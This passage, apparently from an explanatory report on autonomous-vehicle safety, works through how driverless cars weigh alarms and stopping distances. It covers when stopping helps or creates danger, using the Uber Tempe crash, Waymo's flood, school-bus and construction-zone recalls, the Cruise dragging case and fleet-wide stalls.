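The same alarm can therefore justify a stop in one place and not in another. The monitor from the earlier example flags 95% of dangerous frames and 5% of harmless ones. Where one frame in 100,000 is dangerous, about 0.02% of its alarms are real, too few to justify stopping for a single alarm. Where one frame in 1,000 is dangerous, nearly 2% are real, and the car should stop. The harm from a needless stop also varies. On a quiet street it delays the passengers by a few seconds, but on a freeway a lorry close behind may be unable to avoid a collision.

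Most planners have a response between driving on and stopping. The costs in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost if the scene is harmless | Cost if the hazard is real |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 1 | 200 |
| Stop | 20 | 10 |

Averaged over the two possibilities, the loss is lowest if the car continues when p is below 0.12%, slows when p is between 0.12% and about 9%, and stops when p is higher. If the car could only continue or stop, it should stop when p is above about 2%. Being able to slow lets it respond to much weaker evidence and avoid many needless stops.

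Slowing down is useful only if it reduces the harm or gives the car time to find out more. It doesn't help if the car still drives into deep water, for example. If the loss from slowing for a real hazard is 900 instead of 200, slowing is the best response only when the probability p of a real hazard is between about 1% and 2%. Above that, the car should stop.

Developers rarely know p or the costs this precisely. A network's confidence is a poor estimate of p, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed, and people disagree about how many needless stops one avoided injury is worth. But any rule for responding to alarms implies a trade-off between needless stops and injuries.

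### What a second alarm is worth

The car can also wait for more evidence. Each alarm multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by the share of dangerous frames that the monitor flags divided by the share of harmless frames it flags. For the monitor above, this factor is 95/5 = 19. If one frame in 1,000 is dangerous, p rises to 1.9% after one alarm, 27% after two and 87% after three. With the costs in the table, the car would slow down at the first alarm and stop at the second.

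This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but they often persist. If a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, a second alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, raising p only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Ten more frames of the same odd shadow add little evidence. A different sensor would add more, and so would a closer view, which is a good reason to follow the National Academies' advice to slow down and approach an object that the vision system cannot identify.

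A frame without an alarm also counts as evidence, so if errors are independent, one clean frame after one alarm returns p to 0.1%. A planner that released the brakes whenever p fell below the threshold would make the car lurch, and might send it forward because of a single missed detection. Engineers therefore often use *hysteresis*, requiring stronger evidence of safety to move off again than to keep driving.

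### How early an alarm has to come

Waiting uses up road. In words, the stopping-distance formula from the fog example is

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

During the reaction time, which includes computing and the delay before the brakes work, the car continues at full speed. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels v²/(2a) while braking, which is the second term. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) travels 9 metres before it brakes and 27 metres while braking, or 36 metres in all. At 65 mph it takes 85 metres to stop.

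The stopping distance divided by the speed gives the deadline for deciding to brake, in seconds before the vehicle would reach the hazard. If the detector can first pick out the object at 100 metres, the vehicle can collect evidence from then until the deadline.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Latest decision before reaching the hazard | Time to collect evidence, from 100 m | Stopping distance at 3 m/s², as on a slippery road |
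|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 16 m | 1.4 s | 7.5 s | 26 m |
| 40 mph | 36 m | 2.0 s | 3.6 s | 62 m |
| 65 mph | 85 m | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 155 m |

A rule that requires five flagged frames at 10 frames a second adds a delay of 0.4 seconds. At 40 mph the car has ample time for this delay, but at 65 mph it uses up nearly all the time available. On a slippery road at 65 mph, the car cannot stop for an object first detected at 100 metres even if it brakes at the first alarm.

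A car loses most of its speed in the last few metres of braking, so braking even slightly late can lead to a high-speed collision. If a car at 40 mph brakes one second after the latest safe moment, it covers 18 of the 27 metres it needs to stop before braking begins, and hits the obstacle at about 33 mph. Braking gently while the alarm is being checked reduces this risk. At 65 mph, one second of braking at 2 metres per second squared shortens the total stopping distance by about 10 metres, and passengers will hardly have noticed if the alarm proves false.

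Some hazards appear too late for a car to detect them and then stop. On 23 January 2026 a child ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a driverless Waymo struck the child, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, are investigating the collision. If a child appears 10 metres ahead, a car with the reaction time and braking above can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 19 mph. In such places the car has to slow before a child appears, based on the school, the time of day and the row of parked cars.

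### The second that Uber's software waited

Uber's test car in Tempe had enough time to stop. It was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The formula gives a stopping distance of 42 metres at that speed, so the car could have stopped in time if it had decided to brake at least 2.1 seconds before impact. It therefore had about 3.5 seconds to work out what she was doing.

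The software lost those seconds because it discarded the record of her past movement each time it relabelled her. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, at 1.5 seconds before impact it detected her partly in the lane and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it detected her fully in the lane, where it could no longer steer around her, and only then classed the situation as an emergency.

The system then held back the brakes for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay, called *action suppression*, because the system raised many false alarms and they did not want the car to brake hard unnecessarily. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and calculate another path, or the safety driver time to take over. She had been looking at her phone. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber had designed the system to brake hard only if that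 would prevent a collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would not have prevented the crash, but it could have made it much less severe. The car was then roughly 22 metres from the pedestrian. If it had immediately slowed at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's system allowed, it would have reached her at under 20 mph. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual speed would have been higher, though she would also have had more time to get clear.

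Requiring repeated evidence can be sensible when a hazard is far away, but action suppression also required it when delay was most dangerous, even if the evidence had been building up for more than four seconds. A rule based on the remaining distance would have allowed less delay as the car got closer. The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management. Uber later removed the suppression and changed the software to brake to reduce the force of a crash it could not avoid.

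### Slowing for a flood

In the incident behind Waymo's flood recall, the car detected the danger in time but responded too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's formal notice of the defect to the regulator, NHTSA, says the car detected water that it might be unable to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo described the defect as a tendency, on higher-speed roads, to slow but not stop for a flooded lane that might be impassable. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April.

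Slowing is a sensible first response to water on the road. Most of it is shallow, and a car that stopped for every puddle would be a hazard in heavy rain. But cameras and lidar measure the surface of the water much better than its depth, so the evidence may hardly improve as the car approaches. The car may then reach the last point from which it can stop before the water without knowing how deep it is. On a slippery road at 40 mph, that point is about 62 metres from the water's edge, and closer if the car has already slowed. A planner that continues by default when the depth is unknown will drive into the water even if it is deep. The safer rule is to start braking to a stop at that point unless something has shown that the water is shallow, such as another car driving through it.

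Waymo's interim remedy avoided the need for this decision. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) of all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from higher-speed roads with an elevated risk of flooding. The cars don't have to judge water any better for this to work, but Waymo has to predict where floods will occur, which is easier for a low crossing in a storm than for a burst water main. In a letter about the recall, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

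### Moving off too early

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and wait until the bus driver switches off the lights and retracts the arm. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for these buses and then drove on while the signals were still active.

The perception stage had recognised the bus in these cases. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to its planning rules. Its software includes features meant to keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school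 bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

Engineers could easily miss a fault like this by testing each part separately. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average, and the rule about priority vehicles had not changed. The error came from combining them at a school bus, where a car must stay stopped even if it is in the way. Traffic law does not let a driver trade the risk to children against the bus's convenience, so a planner needs to treat the stop signal as a constraint that overrides any such trade-off.

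Waymo identified the behaviour in October. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the same month after media reports. Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The new software no longer ranks clearing the way above waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

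Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo responded that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone reports the car and the police act.

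At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo moved off and one right behind it.

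The car noticed the bus, stopped, and asked for help, but then drove on because the agent answered wrongly. No change to the rule about priority vehicles could have prevented this. Developers can reduce the danger by weighing the agent's answer against the car's own evidence. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and agents answer correctly 98% of the time. If an agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are active is still 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or about 16%. That is far too high for driving past a school bus, and getting a second opinion would take only a few more seconds.

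A later recall also concerned cars that failed to stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo had followed a police officer's directions at a junction before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall on 19 November. A human driver would normally assume an order to stop still applies when a passing van hides the officer who gave it. Software needs an explicit memory of the order and a rule for when it expires. Uber's software lacked a similar memory when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

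### Into the construction zones

Closed freeway lanes have caused Waymo more problems than floods or school buses. The first events in its recall happened in Phoenix, Arizona, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. The closures were planned in advance, so the company did not need to rely on the cars to notice these zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures and response to them.

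On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards when deciding how to drive, or both.

An invented example shows how poor recognition and wrong priorities can combine. A planner adds up the penalties for each possible path and picks the path with the lowest total. Staying in the current lane behind a hazard has a penalty of 5. The penalty for moving between the cones is a weight of 10 multiplied by the probability that the next lane is closed. If the software puts that probability at 0.3, the penalty is 3 and the car enters the closed lane. Doubling the weight to 20 raises the penalty to 6, and the car stays in its lane.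 But if poor recognition lowers the probability to 0.2, the penalty is 4 and the car enters the closed lane anyway. Correcting the priorities is therefore not enough when the car only partly recognises the cones.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. To address both causes, it changed the software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and allow more remote assistance for cars that had entered a construction zone. It started installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June.

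The entries resumed in the autumn. Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them (a "traffic break"). It briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

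A traffic break is a hazard made of familiar parts. Each patrol car is an ordinary vehicle moving slowly, and overtaking a slow vehicle is usually correct. Here it is dangerous, because the officers are driving slowly to signal that traffic should stay behind them. The June remedy had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

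California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order covers both carrying passengers and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). He told KQED that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the incidents of 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

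Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". It also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets, while continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The pause did not affect trips on city streets. The company cites a crash record much better than that of human drivers, but that record is an average over all its driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation such as a closed lane with people working in it.

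Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June remedy reduced the rate of these entries. The recall documents describe 13 cars entering zones in April and May, and at least eleven incidents from October to 9 November, including three on 9 November. The two counts can't be compared without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove or how many closures they met. The DMV's objection does not depend on the rate, because it had allowed freeway driving to resume on the understanding that Waymo had corrected the problem.

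On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles running the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo says a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it. Continuing is a separate failure, because a car that has missed the cones still passes barriers, parked machinery and workers, and each gives it another chance to detect the closure. As of 30 November, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, much like the interim remedy for floods. Before California lifts its restriction, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

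## How a vehicle comes to a safe stop, and when stopping creates danger

Once the planner determines that a trip cannot continue, the car has to find and reach a place to stop, perhaps with a broken sensor or computer. It then has to stay safe there until someone moves it.

### Four ways to end a trip

A car can brake in its own lane, pull over, drive on slowly to a safer place, or hand over to a human driver.

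| Way to stop | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Brakes, and enough steering to hold the lane | Another vehicle hits the car from behind, or the car blocks the road |
| Pull over | Brakes, full steering, and sensors that cover the space beside the car | A collision while changing lanes or with someone at the kerb |
| Drive on to an exit or depot | Nearly the whole driving system, at lower speed | A second fault on the way |
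| Hand over to a driver | The whole driving system, until the driver has taken over | The driver responds late or not at all |

Handing control to the driver works only if the car can keep driving for a while despite the problem. If a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 60 mph covers about 270 metres in that time. The driver may also be asleep, and a driverless taxi has no driver at all, so the car needs to be able to stop on its own.

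The choice between staying in the lane and moving out of it depends partly on how long the car will stand there. Let h_lane and h_side be the chances per minute that another vehicle hits the car in the lane and at the roadside, T the number of minutes before someone removes it, and m the risk of the manoeuvre itself. Moving is safer when

m < (h_lane − h_side) · T

Suppose a stopped car has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of being hit in a motorway lane and a 1 in a million chance on the shoulder, and recovery takes 20 minutes. Waiting on the shoulder then lowers the chance of being hit by about 0.2 percentage points, so the car should pull over unless the manoeuvre has more than a 1 in 500 chance of causing a crash. If both chances of being hit are a hundred times smaller on a quiet street, the limit falls to about 1 in 50,000, and a car with doubtful steering should probably stay where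 it is. These numbers are invented to illustrate why no single way of stopping is always the safest.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare the same options for private cars. They consider stopping in a motorway lane so dangerous that there is a strong incentive to move the car to the shoulder. But moving it is also risky, because a faulty car may swerve into the next lane, a remote operator may lose the connection halfway, and a car that sets off after standing still can confuse nearby drivers. Sometimes both staying and moving are unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest excluding roads where this could happen from the operational design domain (ODD), even if the car can drive on them perfectly well. This could exclude many bridges and tunnels without a shoulder.

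A serious fault may leave a vehicle no choice in how it stops. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked faults by how well the vehicle could still drive. The ranking appears in the engineering firm Exponent's technical investigation, which Cruise (2024) made public.

| Level | What has happened | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of its shift |
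| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the secondary system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

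The most serious faults therefore leave the car stopped where it is most dangerous. A company can reduce the danger by making such stops rarer or by removing stopped cars faster, which lowers T.

Steering as well as braking is sometimes a better way to avoid a collision than braking alone. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) tested manoeuvres that also steer around the obstacle. These avoided 81% of collisions and cut the average remaining impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. Steering only helps if there is free space beside the obstacle and the car's sensors can confirm it, which a fault may prevent.

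### Keeping a stop ready

A car that has lost its main computer cannot plan where to stop. In a common solution, the planner calculates an emergency trajectory along with every normal one, branching off it and ending at a standstill. The planner sends both to a separate controller that can brake and steer. If new plans stop arriving, the controller follows the stored emergency trajectory.

The planner adopts a new normal trajectory only if it has found a safe stop that branches off it. Otherwise, the car carries out the safe stop it already has. So if the first plan included a safe stop, the car always has one available, as long as other road users behave within the limits assumed in planning.

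Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph, the planner sends new plans ten times a second, and the controller takes over after three fail to arrive. The car covers 5 metres before the controller takes over. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes another 53 metres and six seconds. The stored trajectory must therefore stay free of obstacles for nearly 60 metres without an update. If a pedestrian steps out in the fourth second, a car following the stored trajectory blindly will not react.

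*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that stopping without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other manoeuvre. A backup system therefore needs at least one working sensor that faces the direction of travel. It also helps to update the stopping plan as often as possible. In the remote driving system described in *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), the vehicle calculates a new stopping manoeuvre, with its own path and speeds, at every time step.

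### Which parts must survive a fault

Many machines are safe when they are switched off. A lift's brakes, for example, clamp shut when the power fails. A car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot safely switch off at once, because it must keep steering and braking for several seconds after a fault.

Engineers describe such requirements with three terms. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that publications define them inconsistently or not at all. In the usual sense, a *fail-safe* system switches to a defined safe state after a fault. A *fail-degraded* system continues its job with reduced performance. A *fail-operational* system continues at full performance, though some authors also use the term for a system that keeps only its core functions running until it reaches a safe state.

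The terms can apply to a whole vehicle or to one part, and the term that fits the vehicle may not fit the part. If the main computer fails and a simpler backup stops the car in its lane, the vehicle has failed safely, but only because its braking system continued to work. The main computer should also be *fail-silent*, meaning it stops sending commands once it has failed. Otherwise it might send a command to steer left while the backup sends one to go straight.

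To brake in its lane after any single fault, a car needs two ways to apply the brakes, a second computer to command them, and a second power supply. If everything shared one supply, its failure could disable both the main and backup equipment. The car also needs backup steering, since even a short stop may happen on a bend. To pull over, it needs enough sensors on the backup system to see the kerb and the adjacent lane.

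After the first fault, the car depends on parts that no longer have a backup. Suppose the backup brakes fail on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that they fail is less than 1 in a million during a 30-second pull-over, but 1 in 20,000 during a half-hour drive to the depot. A company might accept the risk of the longer drive for an empty car moving slowly through the city, but perhaps not for a car carrying passengers on a motorway.

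This calculation assumes that the two parts fail independently. Two computers that run the same program can crash on the same input, and one flooded compartment can disable two power supplies. Kröger and Brettin point to nuclear power plants, where engineers learned that making a total failure extremely unlikely requires emergency generators of different designs, not just more generators of one design. For a car, that favours a backup with different and preferably much simpler software.

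### What a remote assistant can do

In the simplest kind of remote assistance, the car sends a question to a person, who answers it. The Waymo in Austin, for example, sent a question about whether a school bus had its signals on. In other cases, the car proposes one or more paths and the person picks one. Under the German rules that Kröger and Brettin describe, the person can also suggest a different manoeuvre if the stationary car requests one, but the car carries it out only if its software accepts it.

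Remote driving gives the human much more responsibility. In *Trajectory Guidance*, the operator supplies the path, watches continuously while the vehicle follows it, and is fully responsible for safety. Delay also matters far more, because at 30 mph the vehicle travels 4 metres before video delayed by 0.3 seconds reaches the operator.

Losing the connection also affects remotely driven and self-driving cars differently. A remotely driven car loses its driver, so the vehicle in *Trajectory Guidance* makes an emergency stop if the network fails completely. A self-driving car can continue without a connection until it needs an answer from a remote operator, at which point it gets stuck.

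Kröger and Brettin doubt that people can do this work reliably. An operator may have nothing to do for a long time and then have to understand a strange situation quickly, perhaps while looking after several cars. Most of the information comes from the stranded car's own sensors, which may be the reason it stopped. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely but expect experience to reduce them.

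They also collected almost 30 reasons for an emergency stop and, with a group of up to eight people, worked through the possible consequences of five. In most cases the car could start and complete the stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or went beyond its design. Many of the sequences ended with the car returning to traffic for a while to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. They did not estimate how likely any of these outcomes were.

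### The Cruise that moved after it had stopped

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

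Exponent investigated for Cruise and found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed. The software was designed to respond to a collision according to its severity, which it estimated partly from the location of the impact. The car would make an emergency stop and stay in place after the most serious collisions, and move to the edge of the outermost lane after milder ones.

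The software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out where the impact had been. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose the milder response.

Even that response should have left the car where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software still directed the car to move over. If either the impact location or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

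A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. No part of the system recognised that a person was under the car, but her body was resisting its motion, so one wheel had turned a different distance from the others. After 5.8 seconds, a check on the wheel sensors detected the mismatch and put the car into a degraded state, and it came to rest three seconds later. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that without this check the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

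In the earlier inequality, m can be very large for a car that has just hit something it has not identified. Waiting a few minutes on a street with a 25 mph limit adds little risk by comparison. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman wants the car to stay still until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be under the car.

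Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that the dragging would not have happened if the car had waited for their confirmation. Koopman suspects that criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them clear the lane quickly. If so, trying to keep stopped cars from blocking traffic increased the danger of a car moving after a crash.

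California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging. The law firm Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meetings with officials. Cruise staff tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

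### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, cars had the opposite problem and waited too long for human confirmation. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

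Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers sometimes added to the congestion. Waymo does not say how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted.

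Such a backlog can build up suddenly. Suppose 40 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 80 a minute. On a normal day, 20 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 100, the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes two and a half minutes to reach an assistant. The same staff could handle three times the normal load, but at five times the load they fall further behind every minute. The backlog's growth slows only when so many cars have stopped that few of them reach another traffic light without power.

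Some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. To clear such a jam, someone may have to release the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the software and the assistants deal with each car separately.

Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and expand its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 had already received.

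Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Reducing them makes sense at a dark traffic light, where the rule is simple and traffic is usually slow. Doing so would be harder to justify after a collision or at a school bus, where a wrong decision could kill someone. The new information helps only with power cuts, but other events can also make many cars ask for help at once.

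### Stranded on the Fourth of July and in the November storm

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that large crowds were trying to leave while the bridge was closed. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". Some cars ran out of power, and some stood still so long that tow trucks had to remove them.

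A car stuck in stationary traffic has not misinterpreted anything, and a human driver would have been stuck there too. A flat battery is a planning failure, because Waymo could have kept cars with little charge away from an event certain to draw crowds. But some of the cars may also have stopped because they needed help. Many people in the area lost phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection cannot get the help it needs. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. Neither Waymo nor the broadcaster gives a breakdown of the causes, so nobody outside the company can tell how many cars stopped because of uncertainty and how many were stuck in traffic.

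The cause was clearer on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it blocked one of the few lanes other cars could still use. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger reported that his Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half as it met flooded streets, and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling at once.

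These cars stopped, unlike the one that had driven into a flood in April. Stopping is the safer mistake for the people inside. The morning these cars stopped, firefighters rescued two people whose cars were stuck in floodwater elsewhere in the city. On Oak Street, though, the stopped car put other drivers at some risk because they had to wait or go through deeper water. Pulling over repeatedly also gives the car little new information about the next street. A dispatcher with a map of the flooding could have ended the trip after the second or third stop.

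Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. It said it had followed the storm in advance and had already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but this was evidently not enough. When forecasters predicted more storms the following week, Waymo acted earlier and stopped all its San Francisco trips from 4 a.m. on 23 November, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines*. A fleet that is already in its depots does not have to find hundreds of safe places to stop in a flood, but passengers lose the service for as long as the weather is uncertain.

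In a storm or power cut, cars with the same software may all stop for the same reason within minutes, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. The cars also share the same remote assistants and phone network. Developers will not find this problem by testing one car at a time. They would have to simulate hundreds of cars meeting the same flood or power cut, with a realistic number of remote assistants.

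### Stopped in the way

Some places are dangerous to stop in even for a moment. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that became stranded on the tracks in November 2026 with nobody in the driver's seat. With the barriers down and the warning lights flashing, the car reversed through a barrier to clear the tracks. The barrier was damaged, but there was no report of a train hitting the car. Breaking the barrier was better than waiting for the train. A planner that treated every barrier as an absolute limit would have kept the car on the tracks, though a better planner would not have entered the crossing until there was room to leave it.

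A stopped car can also harm people who are not near it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In March 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance until a first responder steered the car away by hand. In 2023, San Francisco's transport agency complained that driverless taxis repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and held up buses and trams. The same year, about ten stopped together in the city's narrow North Beach streets and could not clear the road. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

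These reports show that the problem is real, but not how often it occurs. People report the cases that cause trouble, and nobody publishes the number of uneventful stops or how many minutes each blocked ambulance lost. The collection also mixes different failures. For example, it lists the Cruise crash as a stopping incident, although the dragging happened because the car did not stay stopped.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents of various kinds. San Francisco officials told CNN that the city often has to send police officers to deal with stalled robotaxis. Waymo replied that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. It also said it had more than halved the emergency calls it makes about passengers, many of which concern people who do not get out at the end of a ride.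 Fewer calls should save responders time, but they do not address cars that block the road.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also misses this harm, because it counts only crashes. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance by three minutes, the patient may die, and the robotaxi would not appear in any crash record. To include such cases, cities and companies would have to record every time a stopped car delays an emergency vehicle, and for how long.

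Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers, firefighters and road workers, so that a responder can wave a car out of the way. This would be much faster than calling a remote assistant, especially when the phone network is overloaded. But a car that moved for anyone who waved would be easy to misdirect, so the car has to recognise who is entitled to give the order. It also has to check for people in its path before it obeys.

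## What standards and regulators ask developers to show

Regulators can investigate crashes and recalls after they happen, but before a car goes on the road, they depend mostly on evidence that its developer has chosen and collected. Engineering standards describe what this evidence should cover, and several governments have now written similar requirements into law.

### Faults and integrity levels

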